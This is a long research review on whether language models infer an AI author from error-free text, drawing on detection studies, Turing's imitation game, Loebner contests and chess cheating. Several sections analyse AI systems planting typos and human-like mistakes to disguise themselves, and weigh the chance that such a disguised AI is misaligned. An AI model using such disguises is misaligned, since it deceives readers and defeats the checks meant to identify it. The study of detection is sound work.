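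Dates can help separate these explanations. Half of the documents would be dated 2015 and half 2026, with wording that suits either year. An error-free document from 2015 can suggest a careful person but hardly an AI. If removing errors makes the continuation more AI-like by the same amount for both dates, the model has probably inferred only a more careful writer. If the effect is larger for 2026, the difference is evidence that the model has inferred an AI. The calculations about length also predict that this difference will be larger in long documents than in short ones, at least up to the length where the best-proofread human texts become the more likely explanation.

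The same documents could test the methods that take less work. For every version, researchers would record the model's answer, its byline, the label comparison and a probe's score, then see which of these changed when the continuations did. They would have to train the probe on the same kind of document, because Laubrock's probes transferred badly. They could also remove the probe's direction from the model's activations while it was writing. If the extra effect in 2026 disappeared and the writing otherwise stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model was using its guess about the author.

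## Which features do models take as signs of a human author?

The best current models often cite grammar slips or precise factual detail as reasons a text looks human. They treat hedging as a sign of AI prose, though one might expect it from a careful person. A model can identify the author correctly and still give a poor reason, so a feature it cites matters to the argument about flawless text only if that feature really is more common in one kind of writing and the model's judgement depends on it.

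### How well current models identify an author

Desai and colleagues ran the largest test of this ability. They gave 72 models from 13 developers one document at a time, with no web access and no other writing to compare it with. The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, Wikipedia articles and academic writing. Each model estimated how much of the *prose* AI had written, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave a separate estimate for the *ideas*, meaning what the author chose to say. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a verdict of "AI".

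Ten of the models judged all 36,427 usable documents, and all 72 models judged a sample of 860 of them. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in the sample, first for prose and then for ideas.

| Model | Human ideas and prose (229 texts) | AI ideas, human prose (50) | AI ideas and prose (287) | Human ideas, AI prose (294) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 97 / 89 | 81 / 99 |
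| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 64 | 96 / 89 | 78 / 96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 / 100 | 96 / 72 | 99 / 91 | 80 / 97 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100 / 100 | 100 / 62 | 97 / 94 | 79 / 98 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 99 / 100 | 76 / 40 | 95 / 85 | 62 / 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86 / 87 | 56 / 58 | 90 / 82 | 53 / 65 |

Models have become much better at this in two years. On average across the four kinds of text, GPT-4o got both verdicts right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Fable 5.2 91%. Among the 61 models with a score for general capability, accuracy had a 0.94 correlation with that score.

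The best models still misjudged the prose in about a fifth of the texts that had human ideas and AI prose. Some of these texts were barely edited. In one dataset, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2% of the words. So a human text can still look human after an AI has corrected it.

These verdicts show that a strong model can find plenty of evidence about an author in a text. Like the answers in Laubrock's study, they don't show which author a model infers when it simply continues a document.

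### The reasons models give

Desai and colleagues asked the models to list their observations before giving a verdict, quoting the text for each one and noting whether it suggested a person or an AI. They then sorted the explanations that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave for 2,432 documents into 119 features of prose and 132 features of ideas. Several of these features match earlier research on AI writing, but they did not measure how reliably each one separates human text from AI text.

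Opus 5.5 argued in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts that a date in the text put it before the era of language models. The researchers tested this cue directly by taking 190 documents that mentioned a year and changing every year to 2026. For each of Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose changed, and at most four on ideas. About as many changed when the researchers ran the original text twice. The dates appeared in the explanations but had little or no effect on the verdicts, presumably because the texts held enough other evidence.

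The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend on dates. After the change, it switched 29 verdicts on ideas to "AI" and one to "human". When it judged the same text twice, it switched eight to "AI" and three to "human".

A model could cite a typo as a reason that sounds good but hardly affects its answer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on who wrote the prose in 97% of documents, but their lists of decisive evidence overlapped much less (0.63, where 1 means identical). Older models' explanations were often wrong. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 human texts. GPT-4o labelled 78 correctly, but human annotators rejected its explanation for 37 of those. Across the models tested, the most common fault was relying on vague or irrelevant features.

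Few features are reliable across all models and subjects. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reviews earlier research, including a test of 284 features on texts by 27 models in ten subject areas. Only measures of lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, stayed reliable throughout.

Desai and colleagues' results show which of these features models mention, but not how much each one affects the verdict, because the researchers did not add or remove errors, hedges or details while keeping the rest of a text the same.

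### Typos and grammar slips

People make more surface errors than AI, though the gap depends heavily on the kind of text. In the three collections that Pudasaini and colleagues checked, people made anywhere from almost the same number of errors as AI to nearly twice as many.

At least one strong model has cited language errors as evidence of a human author. In an example from Desai and colleagues, a person retold an AI-invented story about a lantern and a firefly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI and the prose to a person, and its explanation gave ungrammatical phrases such as "mistook greatness with size" as the deciding evidence about the prose. By contrast, the smaller models in Laubrock's study barely used capitalisation errors when judging short German messages.

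Even if a model relies on slips, their absence may be much weaker evidence than their presence. Suppose that 60% of human letters and 5% of AI letters contain a typo (invented figures). A typo is then 12 times as common in human letters, but a lack of typos is only 2.4 times as common in AI letters (95% against 40%). Fable 5.2's verdict on the firefly story therefore only weakly supports the idea that models take clean text as a sign of an AI author.

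### Hedges

The models in Desai and colleagues' study cited hedging (qualifying a claim with phrases such as "this may suggest") and diplomatic softening as signs of AI prose, although admitting doubt might seem more human than never doing so.

Models had some reason to associate hedging with AI. When Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon described the style of each developer's models, both wrote that GPT models' news articles hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence. Kirichenko also cites a comparison of 225 argumentative texts in which AI made a show of uncertainty more than people did, with a wider gap between what the words said and what they meant.

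AI writing also has a related habit of saying what a claim does *not* mean. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. It was even more common in papers they had GPT models write from real titles and abstracts. Models used the phrase more when told to be honest, and the raters whose preferences shape post-training favoured answers that contained it. The researchers suspect that raters reward a disclaimer in a single answer without seeing how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper.

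If hedging also comes from post-training, which they did not test, a predictor would have to read a lot of assistants' text to learn to associate it with AI. A predictor trained on data from before 2022 would have no reason to make that association. Asking a current predictor to "sound less certain" could make it *more* likely to infer an AI author. The effect probably depends on genre, since human scientists hedge often.

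### Specific detail

Models cite precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Earlier work on IdeaLens, a detector of AI ideas, found a similar pattern, according to Desai and colleagues: people tie their claims to particular cases, while AI offers remedies that would still apply to a different problem. For example, an AI might write "Improve communication between teams," which would fit almost any company's report, while a person might write "The night crew cannot open the day crew's valve log," which describes a problem at one company.

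A long report full of exact and correct particulars may give a model conflicting evidence about its author. The lack of substantive errors should suggest an AI if people usually get a few things wrong, but the particulars themselves may suggest a person. A page of generalities can also be free of substantive errors, because it says little that could be wrong, and a model may well take that page for AI writing. Anyone measuring the effect of errors therefore has to keep the amount of detail the same.

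Detail is also an unreliable sign of a human author. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon described Claude's opinion articles as dense with accurate real-world detail. Desai and colleagues report that GPT models tend to stay general where others would supply specifics, and that Gemini invents named sources and quotations in its news articles. A predictor trained mostly on GPT output would learn a stronger link between detail and human authors than one trained mostly on Claude's.

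### Personal habits

Odd personal habits can be much stronger evidence than a typo, because they can identify a particular person. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but the model named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also identified Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new short story, citing her fragmentary sentences with missing subjects and the story's themes.

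If a model assigns a high probability to Oates having written a page, correcting a comma should hardly lower it. But this applies only to writers whose work the model can recognize. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and for none of the reviews by people it rated as wholly unfamiliar. For most human experts, a predictor has to rely on more general signs of a human author.

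AI editing removes many of these habits. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified who wrote about 41% of a smaller set of private reviews, but only about 15% after Argon had rewritten the reviews to disguise the authors' style.

A model that knows someone's writing habits in detail can evidently reproduce some of them as well as recognise them. Given only a username and the name of a Reddit forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style, then tried to identify the writer of each. It attributed at least one imitation to the target user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew and could already recognise from real comments. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool anyone else.

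### Uneven polish

Both human and AI text can be uneven. People often polish the opening of a report and neglect the appendix, so an uneven document might look human. But Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both noted that Gemini's stories mix curly and straight quotation marks, which a copy-editor would fix. Fable 5.2 correctly named Gemini as the source of one story partly because of its mixed apostrophes and stray spaces. Argon also noticed that Claude's stories contain mid-sentence corrections, as an unrevised draft might.

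A formatting slip can be strong evidence of one particular AI. A document that combines a person's paragraphs with a chatbot's would also be uneven, though neither wrote all of it. These examples all involve small, local slips and don't test the larger pattern of a careful opening and a careless ending, which may be more distinctively human.

### What human readers notice

Early readers of AI text mistook correct grammar for a sign of a human author. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) reports experiments with profiles from dating, home-rental and freelancing sites. Participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Besides correct grammar, they took first-person pronouns, mentions of family and informal language as signs of a person. Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, warned that AI could exploit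 these assumptions to seem "more human than human".

People who often use AI for writing are far better at telling AI text from human text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge whether articles were written by a human or an AI. They used 300 articles, half by humans and half by AI on the same topics. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing scored close to chance on the first 60, although they felt confident. Five frequent users judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

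The inexperienced readers expected people to write more correctly than AI, while the experienced readers had learned that people make more grammatical errors. The inexperienced readers also took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers looked for particular words that AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

One of the five experts relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time. The other four each caught at least 90%.

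Predictive models learn from AI text and from what people write about it, so they could pick up either group's rules. Laubrock suspected that some models had an outdated picture of AI prose, and that picture could have come from discussions like those of 2023.

### Polished human text mistaken for AI

Some writers now worry that good prose will look AI-written. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation to avoid suspicion. They had good reason to worry about older detectors. Kirichenko cites an audit in which freely available ones mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text.

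The best current models rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Desai and colleagues tested models on 9,687 human documents. Gemini 4 Carbon raised one false alarm, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each attributed the prose of 0.10% of the documents to AI, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 2.15%. Four leading models also flagged between 0.5% and 5% of 812 news articles from November 2026 that a commercial detector had labelled human. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

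Evidence from skilled human readers is similar. The 150 human articles in the study by Russell and colleagues came from publications that employ professional editors, such as the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *National Geographic*. By majority vote, the experts flagged none of them as AI-generated.

Professionally edited articles have few surface errors, yet experienced readers and the best models can usually tell that people wrote them. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which clean spelling and grammar are enough to make a strong model infer an AI author. It is weaker evidence about whether a lack of substantive errors would have that effect, because these articles probably contained some.

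How often a model mistakes human work for AI work can also depend on the prompt. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question, it attributed the ideas in 22.9% of human-conceived texts to AI. The rate fell to 2.2% when the prompt included definitions, requested structured reasoning and asked about prose and ideas together. A model continuing a document gets no such instructions, so its implicit guess about the author could be closer to its answers to the bare question.

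Writing conditions can also make a text look more or less like AI writing. A strict specification limits the choice of words, an editor imposes a standard structure, and a website's template sets the formatting. Kirichenko studied this with Russian texts by having four model families write for 45 tasks under different instructions. Some instructions gave a neutral specification, and others included a request to avoid typical signs of AI. Because the same model wrote both texts in each pair, any difference in their scores came from the instructions or from chance.

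Four methods then scored how machine-like each text was: a fixed index of features, a trained classifier, a measure based on another model's predictions, and a language model acting as judge. Changing the instructions lowered the average score from the first three methods and raised the judge's. In another test, removing only the emphasis marks changed a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

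The human and AI texts in this collection also came from different sources, so a classifier given only the source of each text could separate them perfectly in a typical test. A method trained on such a collection may seem to recognise human authors when it has learned to recognise a website's formatting. Similarly, if most of the tidy reports in a predictive model's training data came from AI, the model might infer an AI author from a report's layout, whether or not the sentences contained errors.

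### Typos as proof of sincerity

Typos used to make a writer look careless or uneducated. Hindi's (2026) *Does a typo prove you're human?* reports that Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, now thinks a typo may show that the writer cared enough to write the message personally. The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* and Hollandbeck's (2026) *Contrariwise* both describe job applicants who deliberately add typos to their cover letters to prove they wrote the letters themselves. These reports don't show how common the practice is.

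The effect on the evidence depends on who adds the typos. In the invented example above, 60% of human letters and 5% of AI letters contain a typo. Suppose some senders add a typo to 30% of the letters that would otherwise have been clean.

| Who adds typos | How many times as common a typo is in human letters | How many times as common a clean letter is among AI letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 2.4 |
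| Only people who write their own letters | 14 | 3.4 |
| Only people who send AI letters | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Both groups | 2.1 | 2.4 |

If people who write their own letters and people who use AI deliberately add typos to the same fraction of their clean letters, a typo loses most of its value as a sign of a human author. A clean letter stays as suspicious as before, because the share of clean letters written by AI doesn't change. If only people who write their own letters add typos, clean letters become more suspicious, which puts more pressure on everyone else to add typos too.

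The em dash became known as a sign of AI as it grew more common on the web, a rise that Bestvater and colleagues measured. But 程 (2026), in *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……* (roughly, "To get rid of the AI flavour, people have started writing bad articles on purpose"), reports that GPT-6 Astra now uses em dashes only an eighth as often as people do. If the choice is between a person and that model, an em dash is therefore evidence of a human author.

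A predictor's training data mixes text from before and after such changes. A typo in a letter from 2015 was almost certainly an accident by a human writer, but in a letter from 2026, somebody may have put it there on purpose for readers to notice. A good predictor should therefore give the same typo less weight as a sign of a human author in the newer letter, if it can tell when the letter was written.

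## Can surface mistakes hide an AI author when the substance is flawless?

Typos can hide an AI author from someone who looks only at the spelling. They work less well when no person is likely to have produced the reasoning, because typos don't change the reasoning. To continue such a text, a predictive model has to imitate an author who could have produced both the typos and the reasoning. One candidate is an AI pretending to be human, which may be worse to imitate than an ordinary chatbot.

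### Turing's deliberate mistakes

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considers the objection that machines can't make mistakes, so the interrogator could set some arithmetic problems and pick out the player with no wrong answers. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get them all right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

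Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show in the sort of mistake the machine chose to make. A mistake helps disguise the machine only if a person might have made it.

A sample exchange earlier in Turing's paper contains a very human mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721, and someone who forgot to carry the one into the hundreds column would get 105621. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it may be a joke, his own slip or a misprint.

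The mistakes Turing had in mind are substantive. They hide the machine because they are in the arithmetic, where its accuracy would otherwise reveal it. A machine that misspelt "hundred" but got every sum right could still be identified by its accuracy.

### What fooled the judges in early contests

The Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's game, ran from 1991 to 2019, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025). *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a referee's account of the first contest. Ten judges from the general public spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, and each conversation had a fixed topic. Five judges mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person.

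Commentators worried at the time that a program could win such a contest by imitating typing errors. Weintraub's program did make errors such as "therfore", but Shieber attributes its success to its topic, "whimsical conversation", which made nonsensical replies look intentional.

Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human contestant who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much. Her expertise may also have helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two people, and technical problems had left only two people in the contest, so a judge who followed the instructions and took Clay for a computer had to take a program for a person.

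By 1996, judges in the contest could watch each message as it appeared, which gave programmers a practical reason to imitate typing errors. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1996) complains of having to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. But when Hutchens studied transcripts of earlier contests, the biggest giveaway was that programs repeated themselves word for word, which typing errors would hardly have hidden. Hutchens's program HeX won the 1996 contest, but nobody measured how much its typing errors contributed.

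Other programmers invented characters whose limitations excused their programs' mistakes. Hutchens describes a 1995 entry by Thomas Whalen that played a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and worked during prime-time television. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed Turing's test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language. Critics objected that this persona made the chatbot's bad grammar and ignorance look like immaturity.

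All these disguises excused weak substance, and poor spelling fits a character who knows little. The contests therefore provide little evidence about poor spelling combined with brilliant reasoning. The closest evidence is the judges' reaction to Clay, which suggests that too much knowledge can look inhuman regardless of the typing.

### Three explanations for typos over flawless reasoning

Suppose a long, difficult proof is full of misspelt words, but every step is correct. A careless human genius might have written it. An AI might have written it and imitated human slips. Or a person might have retyped an AI's work and made typos.

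A person could plausibly get the substance exactly right and still make surface mistakes, since some excellent mathematicians spell badly and many write in a second language. Someone who introduces typos while retyping a chatbot's answer need not be dishonest, since they might be copying it into their own notes.

The invented numbers below compare these explanations with a plain AI, one that doesn't try to disguise itself. Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of the four products.

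| Author | Probability after reading the reasoning | Chance of this many typos | Probability after seeing the typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 90% | 0.1% | 3% |
| AI imitating human slips | 1% | 80% | 26% |
| Person retyping AI work | 4% | 30% | 39% |
| Human genius | 5% | 20% | 32% |

The typos almost rule out a plain AI, but they make a disguised AI 26 times as probable as before. The total probability that the reasoning came from an AI falls only from 95% to 68%. If the reasoning were so far beyond human work that a human genius had a prior probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the typos would raise it only to about 1%. The probability would then be 38% for a disguised AI and 57% for a person retyping AI work.

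Typos are also poor evidence that a text's author is a person rather than a good imitator. In the example, the disguised AI is four times as likely as the human genius to make typos, because they are part of its disguise and most geniuses spell well. If the AI made typos exactly as often as human experts do, typos would not be evidence for either author.

A disguised AI may be worse to imitate than a plain one, because a disguise implies that somebody intends to deceive the reader. Suppose that one plain AI in 1,000 is misaligned, counting as plain those whose work people retype, and that one disguised AI in 20 is. The probability that a misaligned AI produced the proof is then 0.14% before we take the typos into account and 1.3% afterwards. The typos therefore make a misaligned AI about nine times more likely, even though they make AI involvement less likely overall.

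This result depends almost entirely on the one-in-20 figure, which nobody has measured. The person using the AI is often the one who wants to deceive. Some job applicants add typos to their cover letters, and a chatbot that adds them on request may just be following instructions. If disguised AIs were misaligned no more often than plain ones, the typos would lower the risk from about 0.10% to 0.07%.

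The added danger depends on what a predictor has learned about who disguises AI text. If most examples in its training data come from students and job applicants, it might imitate an obliging chatbot. If most come from stories about machines passing as human, it could imitate a much more dangerous author.

### Do imitated mistakes look real?

A predictor can distinguish a disguised AI from a careless person if the AI makes the wrong sort of mistake, as Turing suggested. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* by having five language models write faulty solutions to 37 beginners' Java exercises. Each solution had to compile and contain exactly one mistake in its logic, so the models were imitating substantive errors.

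Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing their source. Students had written 205 of them and Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, had written 196. The judges mistook 164 of the 196 AI programs (83.7%) for student work.

We can't tell how well the disguise worked, because the paper doesn't report how often the judges attributed real student programs to students. If that rate was also about 84%, the judges couldn't tell the difference, but if it was close to 100%, they could to some extent.

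The judges also rated how authentic each mistake looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI's mistakes averaged 4.27 and the students' averaged 3.78. A perfect imitation would have scored the same as the students. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* makes a similar point about Turing's game, in which a machine that matched people exactly would pass for the human only half the time.

Keramati and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the kinds of mistakes made. The AI mostly made neat, textbook errors, while the students' errors were more varied.

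| Main mistake in the program | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition, such as a faulty "if" | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off-by-one error or missed edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem or method of solution | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Endless loop, or wrong variable scope or type | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other, including several mistakes at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

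One program is weak evidence of its author, because the kind of mistake in an AI-written program typically multiplies the odds of an AI author by only about 1.3 on these percentages. Ten programs by the same author would multiply the odds by nearly 20 if the mistakes were independent. But part of the difference between the models and real students comes from the instructions, since the models were told to make exactly one mistake per program and students often made several.

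Keramati and colleagues also counted the structural changes needed to turn each AI program into the most similar student program. Claude Sonnet 4's programs needed 16 to 25 changes on average, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5's needed 81 to 101. Evidently, skill at programming doesn't guarantee skill at imitating weak programmers. The imitations were also less realistic for exercises with more student attempts, which were probably the harder ones. This is a reason to doubt that imitation is equally convincing at every level of difficulty, though newer models may do better.

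The best evidence about surface errors comes from research into how well language models cope with typos. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote software that generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout. They asked people whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had keyboard-based typos, and the rest had typos that ignored the layout.

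People have some idea of what a human typo looks like. On average, participants judged 10.0 of the 15 English sentences with keyboard-based typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. The keyboard-based typos looked significantly more natural in 11 of the 12 languages with reported results, all but Arabic.

The study didn't include real human typos, so it can't show whether the better imitations would pass for them. A third of the sentences also had about seven typos for every ten words, which would look odd even if each typo were realistic.

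Language models handled the keyboard-based typos better than the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar human typos appeared in the models' training data. If so, a predictor may give realistic slips a higher probability than crude imitations. It would need to do this to distinguish a careless person from an AI imitating one badly.

### How chess moves give away an engine

Planted bad moves in chess are more like the deliberate arithmetic mistakes Turing described than like bad spelling, because they are errors of substance. A player who secretly copies moves from a chess program can plant some mistakes, but each one sacrifices some of the program's strength, and the remaining good moves can still reveal the cheating.

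Regan's comparison with honest players of the same rating can reveal such cheating. Suppose honest players of a certain rating choose the engine's top move half the time. Over 200 moves, they would match it about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player who copies the engine but deliberately departs from it on 50 moves would match it 150 times, about seven standard deviations above the average for that rating.

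Even after Regan's reduction of up to 15% because moves are not independent, an honest player of that rating would do this well only about once in a billion tries. The 50 planted mistakes don't disguise the engine's help, because an honest player would have differed from the engine's choice about 100 times.

The same 150 matches would be less surprising from a stronger player. If honest players of a higher rating matched the engine 60% of the time, they would do this well about once in 9,000 tries. So even a game with many mistakes can have fewer than we would expect from its supposed player.

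A teacher can compare a student's essay with earlier ones, but few writers have anything like a chess rating, so a predictor reading an anonymous proof has to estimate the author's ability from the text itself. Karvonen's chess model estimated players' skill from their moves alone. For prose, spelling may be part of the estimate, in which case typos could lower it and make flawless reasoning more suspicious.

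For example, suppose 2% of well-spelt human reports have no substantive errors, but only 0.5% of badly spelt ones do, because people who are careless about one thing tend to be careless about others. The absence of substantive errors can then multiply the odds of an AI author by at most 50 in a well-spelt report, but by up to 200 in a badly spelt one. Plain AIs rarely misspell words, so the badly spelt report would start with lower odds of an AI author, and the typos could still help the disguise overall. They would help less if the predictor had learned that bad spelling and perfect reasoning seldom occur together in human work.

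The link between grammar and mathematical skill should be much weaker for people writing in a second language. A predictor that ignored this would too readily mistake a foreign expert's work for an AI's work with errors added as a disguise.

### AI ideas in people's own words

Someone who retypes or rewrites an AI's work makes mistakes of their own, so even a perfect test for fake typos would not detect the AI. Any remaining evidence has to come from the content. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the same name that looks for this evidence. A language model first reduces each document to an outline of its content, and the detector then classifies the outline. Since an outline leaves out most of the original wording, typos should have little effect on the result.

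The researchers had no large collection of documents for which they knew whether a human or an AI had supplied the ideas, so they trained IdeaLens on outlines of a million web documents that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled as human or AI. They assumed that the ideas and prose in each document came from the same source. To stop IdeaLens from learning about style, they paraphrased the outlines. They also trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

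TwiceTold is a dataset for testing detectors on AI ideas in human prose. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in person, working from outlines of AI-written stories without seeing the originals.

| Detector | What it read | AI originals it flagged | People's versions it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | Outline | 96% | 68% |
| ProseLens | Full text | 100% | 0% |
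| Pangram 4 | Full text | 100% | 8% |

Rewriting a story from an outline removed nearly all the evidence that the prose detectors rely on, but left much of the evidence in the ideas. The 68% is imprecise because it comes from only 50 stories (the 95% interval is 54% to 79%). A general-purpose model can now do better. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas in 98% of these stories as AI-generated.

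The stories that IdeaLens missed generally followed their outlines but added new events or details about the imagined world. Twelve of the 16 had speculative or fantasy elements. Some of these misses may not be clear mistakes, because part of the story was the human writer's idea. Given the full text of the people's stories instead of outlines, IdeaLens flagged only 6%, and the researchers suspect that the full text revealed more of these additions.

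They also ran the experiment in reverse, with AI writing documents from human plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the AI received only a topic, but 7% when it received a full outline of a human document. Pangram still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so it was responding to the source of the ideas, not just the length of the instructions.

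When IdeaLens flags a story in human prose, the chance that the story follows an AI's plan depends on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose one such story in 100 follows an AI's plan and IdeaLens catches 68% of those. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 1% of human documents, and at that rate a flagged story would have a 41% chance of following an AI's plan. IdeaLens flagged only 0.01% of web pages from before ChatGPT, and at that rate the chance would be about 99%. The study doesn't show which rate applies to stories.

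Rajendhran and colleagues found that IdeaLens treats generic details, overstated claims and missing drawbacks as signs of AI, and checkable sources and open problems as signs of a person. These signs are quite different from flawless reasoning, so a brilliant AI-written proof with exact details and carefully stated limits could look human to IdeaLens, with or without typos. Chess detectors avoid this problem by measuring how good the moves are, but nobody has a comparable scale for how good a proof a person with a given record could write.

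## Is asking for error-free text the same as observing it?

Asking for error-free text is not the same as observing it. The instruction "make no mistakes" gives a predictor evidence only that somebody wanted error-free work. If somebody instead generates many drafts and discards every one with a mistake, the selection depends on actual errors, so it can change the mix of inferred authors much more.

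An invented example helps to compare the methods. Given a plain request for an engineering report, a predictor imitates people in 75% of its samples and an AI in the other 25%. Of the human imitations, 1% are flawless in substance, compared with 50% of the AI imitations. ("Flawless" means free of substantive errors throughout this example.)

### Instructions and descriptions

The effect of an instruction depends on who usually answers it in the training data. Suppose that "make no mistakes" appears mostly in chatbot logs, and that chatbots wrote 80% of the replies. Adding the instruction would then raise the share of reports that imitate an AI from 25% to 80%, even though only about 40% of the resulting reports would be flawless. If the phrase appeared mostly on exam papers, which people answer, it could lower the AI share instead. To test whether the demand for accuracy matters, researchers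 could compare it with another common chatbot request, such as "make it engaging". If both raise the AI share equally, the cause is probably the chatbot setting rather than the mention of mistakes.

A description such as "reviewers found no errors in this report" makes a claim about the text that follows, but the claim may be false. Let $w$ be how many times as likely a flawless report is to carry this description as a flawed one. Then the probability that the predictor imitates an AI is

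$$P(A \mid \text{description}) = \frac{0.25\,(0.5w + 0.5)}{0.25\,(0.5w + 0.5) + 0.75\,(0.01w + 0.99)}.$$

If people attach the description to flawless and flawed reports equally often, $w$ is 1 and the probability of an AI author stays at 25%. If $w$ is 10, the probability rises to 63%, and about 60% of the reports with that description are flawless.

Developers can make a description more reliable by applying it themselves. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes conditional training, in which an automatic scorer marks passages in the training data as good or bad. Users then begin their prompts with the "good" mark. Korbak used the method to reduce problems such as toxic language and leaks of personal information. If a developer used an accurate error checker as the scorer, $w$ could be in the hundreds, and the mark would affect the inferred author almost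 as much as discarding every flawed report would.

With an ordinary prompt, however, the user has usually made up the description. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this misleads a predictor. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model then picks a box at random but treats its choice as the expert's, it assigns a probability of one to finding the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

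The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which is imposed from outside and carries no information about its usual causes. Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to goals. A user who picks a desired outcome has not observed it, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about the situation. Likewise, a user who types "reviewers found no errors" has learned nothing about who wrote the report. The model may still infer an AI author, because such sentences normally appear when somebody has checked the work.

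### Keeping only the clean samples

Selection doesn't depend on anybody's description. In the example, the user sends the plain request many times and keeps only the flawless reports. Flawless imitations of human authors make up $0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.75\%$ of all samples, and flawless imitations of AI authors make up $0.25 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$. So about 94% of the reports the user keeps are imitations of AI authors.

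The predictor hasn't changed, and it still imitates people in three quarters of its samples. The user would need about eight samples, on average, to get one flawless report, but about 133 to get a flawless imitation of a person. Anyone who could reliably tell imitations of people from imitations of AIs could draw the extra samples and discard the imitations of AIs.

Choosing the cleanest of a few samples has a weaker effect, because there may not be a flawless one. Suppose the user picks a flawless report if there is one and otherwise picks at random. The chance of picking an AI imitation is then 49% with four samples, 75% with ten and 93% with thirty.

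An imperfect checker also weakens the effect. If it passes every flawless report and a tenth of flawed ones, a flawless report is ten times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so the formula with $w = 10$ applies again. About 63% of the reports that pass are AI imitations.

### Rewarding clean text during training

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for clean text, which changes the model itself. They often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the new one and $r(x)$ the reward for text $x$, training tries to maximise

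$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

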